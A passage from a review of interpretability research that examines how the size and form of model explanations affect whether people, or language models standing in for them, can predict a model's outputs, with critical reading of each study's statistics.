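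The evidence from human participants is weak. The differences in response time were not statistically significant, and the researchers ran the search with people only once for each dataset. They had repeated it 100 times in their simulations because the result depends partly on which tree comes first, so a different starting tree might have led to a different result with people too. Participants also saw the trees in the order the method chose, so they had the most practice by the time they reached the later trees, which they answered faster. To check whether practice explained the improvement, the researchers had one person take the same quiz ten times. That person became about two seconds faster, which the researchers considered small next to the improvement they had seen, but a test on one person is weak evidence for ruling out a practice effect in the sixteen other participants.

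An earlier pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk shows why the researchers used so few people. Thirty-three participants worked with a tree that had medium-length paths, and 24 others with a tree that had long ones. The average times were 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, with standard errors of 3.0 and 2.3, so the longer paths did not measurably slow people down. The median time, unlike the average, was higher for the long paths. Piltaver and colleagues did find a consistent effect of question depth, but they compared each person with themselves. When different people see different trees, the variation between people can hide the variation between trees. The researchers estimated that running the full search on Mechanical Turk with samples of this size would have cost around $1,000 and still produced noisy estimates.

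So the study is better evidence for a method than for the claim that the best measure of size changes with the data. Other results also suggest that the data matter. In the wine and mushroom experiment, a tree helped people more than weights on one dataset and less on the other when they could no longer see either.

### Different tasks, different explanations

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* varies both the task and the explanation. It compares feature attributions on three properties: sparsity (most features get a score of zero), faithfulness (the explanation closely reproduces the model's output) and robustness (the explanation changes little between similar inputs).

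Robustness and sparsity trade off against each other. For two inputs to the same model, the robust explanation gave four features the same scores, −0.85, −0.82, 0.12 and 0.74. The sparse explanation kept only two scores per input, −4.00 and 2.00 for one and −1.00 and 0.50 for the other, and the scored features were not all the same. A person reads fewer numbers in the sparse version but has to read a new set for every input.

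The researchers first simulated people with small decision trees that learned each task from ten examples. One version, meant to imitate a person with little time, used only the two highest-scoring features and multiplied each by its value. The researchers used these simulations to derive 17 predictions that one explanation would work better than another. They then tested the predictions on people, who diagnosed imaginary aliens, predicted how a change in one measurement would affect an alien's medical risk score, or decided whether a doctor had relied on a forbidden trait. About ten people did each combination of task and explanation, and each person practised on 10 cases with answers before taking 30 test cases.

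| Task | Prediction from the stand-ins | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a forbidden feature | Faithful best | Faithful beat all the others |
| Counterfactual simulation | Robust best | Robust beat sparse; it beat the rest only among the top half of participants |
| Forward simulation, no time limit | Faithful and sparse equally good | Faithful beat an explanation that was both sparse and robust; sparse beat none |
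| Forward simulation, time pressure | Sparse best | No significant difference among all participants |

Among all participants, only the faithful explanation's advantage in finding a forbidden feature held up fully. For some inputs, the forbidden feature had a score as small as 0.05, so a sparse explanation can leave it out. Across all four rows, 7 of the 17 predictions held for all participants, and 13 held for the half who scored best within each group.

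The result under time pressure bears most directly on explanation size, but it is weaker than the paper's text suggests. The paper reports that the sparse explanation beat the faithful one (p < 0.01), but its table for all participants shows no significant difference. The reported result probably refers to the top half of participants. Thirteen predictions held for that half, and ten of them belong to the table's other three rows. The remaining three are for time pressure, and they include the one about sparse and faithful explanations. If so, the evidence that people in a hurry do better with fewer scores comes from about five people in each group, chosen because they did well. Selecting the best performers after the test also makes each group look more uniform than it was, so the p-values are too small.

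The researchers propose that time pressure could explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether short explanations help forward simulation. The idea is plausible, and the time-and-accuracy formulas predict something similar, but this experiment gives it little support.

Comparing the human results across tasks is also difficult because the researchers used a different model for each task. They chose the pairings for which the stand-ins had shown a clear difference between explanations. Finding a forbidden feature involved a model whose output fluctuates irregularly, counterfactual simulation involved one with a steady trend and small fluctuations, and forward simulation involved one that uses only some of its features at a time. The human results therefore can't be used to separate the effect of the task from that of the model. Both mattered when the researchers tried every combination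 with the stand-ins. For example, a sparse explanation was as good as a faithful one for finding the forbidden feature when the model itself relied on few features. The researchers also picked many of the test cases because the stand-ins had answered them correctly only with the explanation the researchers expected to work best. This is a sensible way to test whether a predicted effect exists, but it exaggerates the size of the effect on ordinary cases.

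Participants who received robust explanations in the counterfactual task often did well without using them, according to what they wrote about their strategies. The explanation's scores were the same for every alien, so people could stop looking at them and learn from the examples that, for instance, a faster pulse lowers the risk score. The robust explanation may have worked best partly because it was easy to ignore, an effect that could not be predicted by counting its parts.

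### How many concepts people can spot

Ramaswamy and colleagues studied explanations of image classifiers, models that label photographs. Each explanation is a weighted sum, like the loan score, but the features are things that may appear in the photograph. In their example, the score for "bedroom" gains 4.2 points if the photograph contains a bed, loses 1.5 for a coffee table, and gains or loses smaller amounts for 35 other objects, down to 0.1 for a flower. Published methods of this kind use between 112 and 1,197 features.

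The researchers recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk. Some got explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and others got example photographs that the model had put in each class, as a comparison. People with concepts looked at a photograph and said whether each concept was present, while the computer kept a running total of the scores for four possible classes. They then chose the class they thought the model would predict.

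| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Share of the concepts present that people spotted | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | |
| Correct predictions | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people took longer and overlooked a larger share of them, yet predictions did not get worse. The researchers computed each prediction from the concepts a person ticked, taking the class with the highest score, so people did not have to add and compare scores or choose a class themselves. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well people spot concepts and leave out the arithmetic that caused trouble in the apartment experiments.

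Accuracy may have held up because methods that shorten an explanation keep the most influential concepts, so those added later tend to have small weights. Overlooking a flower changes the bedroom score by only 0.1 points, compared with 4.2 for the bed. Missing more of the minor concepts therefore doesn't necessarily change which class has the highest score.

The experiment could also have missed a real decline. It had 25 people in the groups with 8 and 16 concepts and 50 in the group with 32, and those 50 saw only five photographs each because ten had been too much. If the reported spread is the spread between people, the difference in accuracy between 8 and 32 concepts has a standard error of almost six percentage points, so the study could reliably detect only a fall of more than ten points.

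The researchers nevertheless recommend an upper bound of 32 concepts. They base it on the falling share of concepts that people spotted and on a separate question about preference, in which participants saw how often explanations of different sizes matched the model and picked the size they liked best. Sixteen concepts got 33 percent of the choices, 8 got 28 percent, 32 got 21 percent and 64 got only 6 percent. Nobody had to simulate the model with 64 concepts, and people predicted its output about as well with the largest explanations they used as with the smallest. The bound is a reasonable guide to how many concepts people are willing to look through, but it does not mark a size at which they stop being able to predict the model. It would also make little sense for a linear model with 32 weights, where every added feature means another multiplication.

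### Extra work and extra information

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of study, which accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. In some studies, the explanation contains everything a person needs for a perfect answer, and the researchers measure whether people can work through it. The paper gives the decision-set experiments as an example. In other studies, nobody knows beforehand whether the explanation contains enough information, and the researchers are partly testing that.

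The number of parts in an explanation measures how much work it takes to use, but not how much information it gives about the model's output. An extra line in a decision set, or an extra weight in the apartment model, gives people more to do without bringing them closer to the right answer, because the shorter version already described its model completely. In Bo and colleagues' explanations of house prices, a list of corrections added numbers but brought the explanation's price about $15,000 closer to the model's on average. A longer explanation there can help or hurt, depending on whether people gain more from the added precision than they lose from the added arithmetic.

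Chen and colleagues propose estimating the information separately, with a machine-learning model in place of the person. They train the model on what participants would see, such as an input and its feature scores, and test whether it can learn to answer correctly. If it can't, people probably can't either, and the researchers can drop that explanation before paying for a study. When the trained models' accuracy differed greatly between two explanations, people's accuracy on the same tasks also did. But the models have no cognitive biases, and Chen and colleagues warn that the models' accuracy is not a forecast of people's accuracy.

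### Language models as stand-ins

Recent studies replace the human participant with a language model, which needs no training on the task and can read explanations written in prose. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) varied the length of these explanations. One model answered a question about a passage, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage. GPT-5-mini did this with and without an explanation naming the parts of the passage that had most influenced the first answer.

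Explanations that listed one influential sentence raised exact matches by an average of 13.8 percentage points over no explanation, and those that listed three raised them by 16.9. Listing single words instead made almost no difference, however many were listed. Combining sentences with words raised exact matches by about 8 points, and this gain did not grow with length. Whether an explanation used sentences, words or both therefore mattered more than how many it listed.

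The gain suggests that the two extra sentences contained useful information. It does not show whether a person would read them or how much longer that would take. A language model needs almost no extra compute to read two more sentences, and it does not skip lines out of impatience.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that the simulator may hardly use the explanation. They asked language models to predict how a classifier would label texts, such as short biographies sorted by profession. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test cases, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5. One simulator scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only the task description and class names, with no explanation, so it must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations raised scores slightly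 for three of the four simulators and lowered them for the fourth.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" was meant to make the simulators rely on the explanations. Poché and colleagues then tested an otherwise empty explanation that revealed which profession each label stood for, and it beat every real method they tested. They add that their results do not prove that simulators ignore explanations. But if adding an explanation barely changes a simulator's answers, those answers probably won't show the effect of making the explanation longer.

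People can take the same shortcut when they know the subject. For example, they can guess that a biography mentioning root canals belongs to a dentist. To guard against this, the experiments with people use invented aliens and meaningless variable names.
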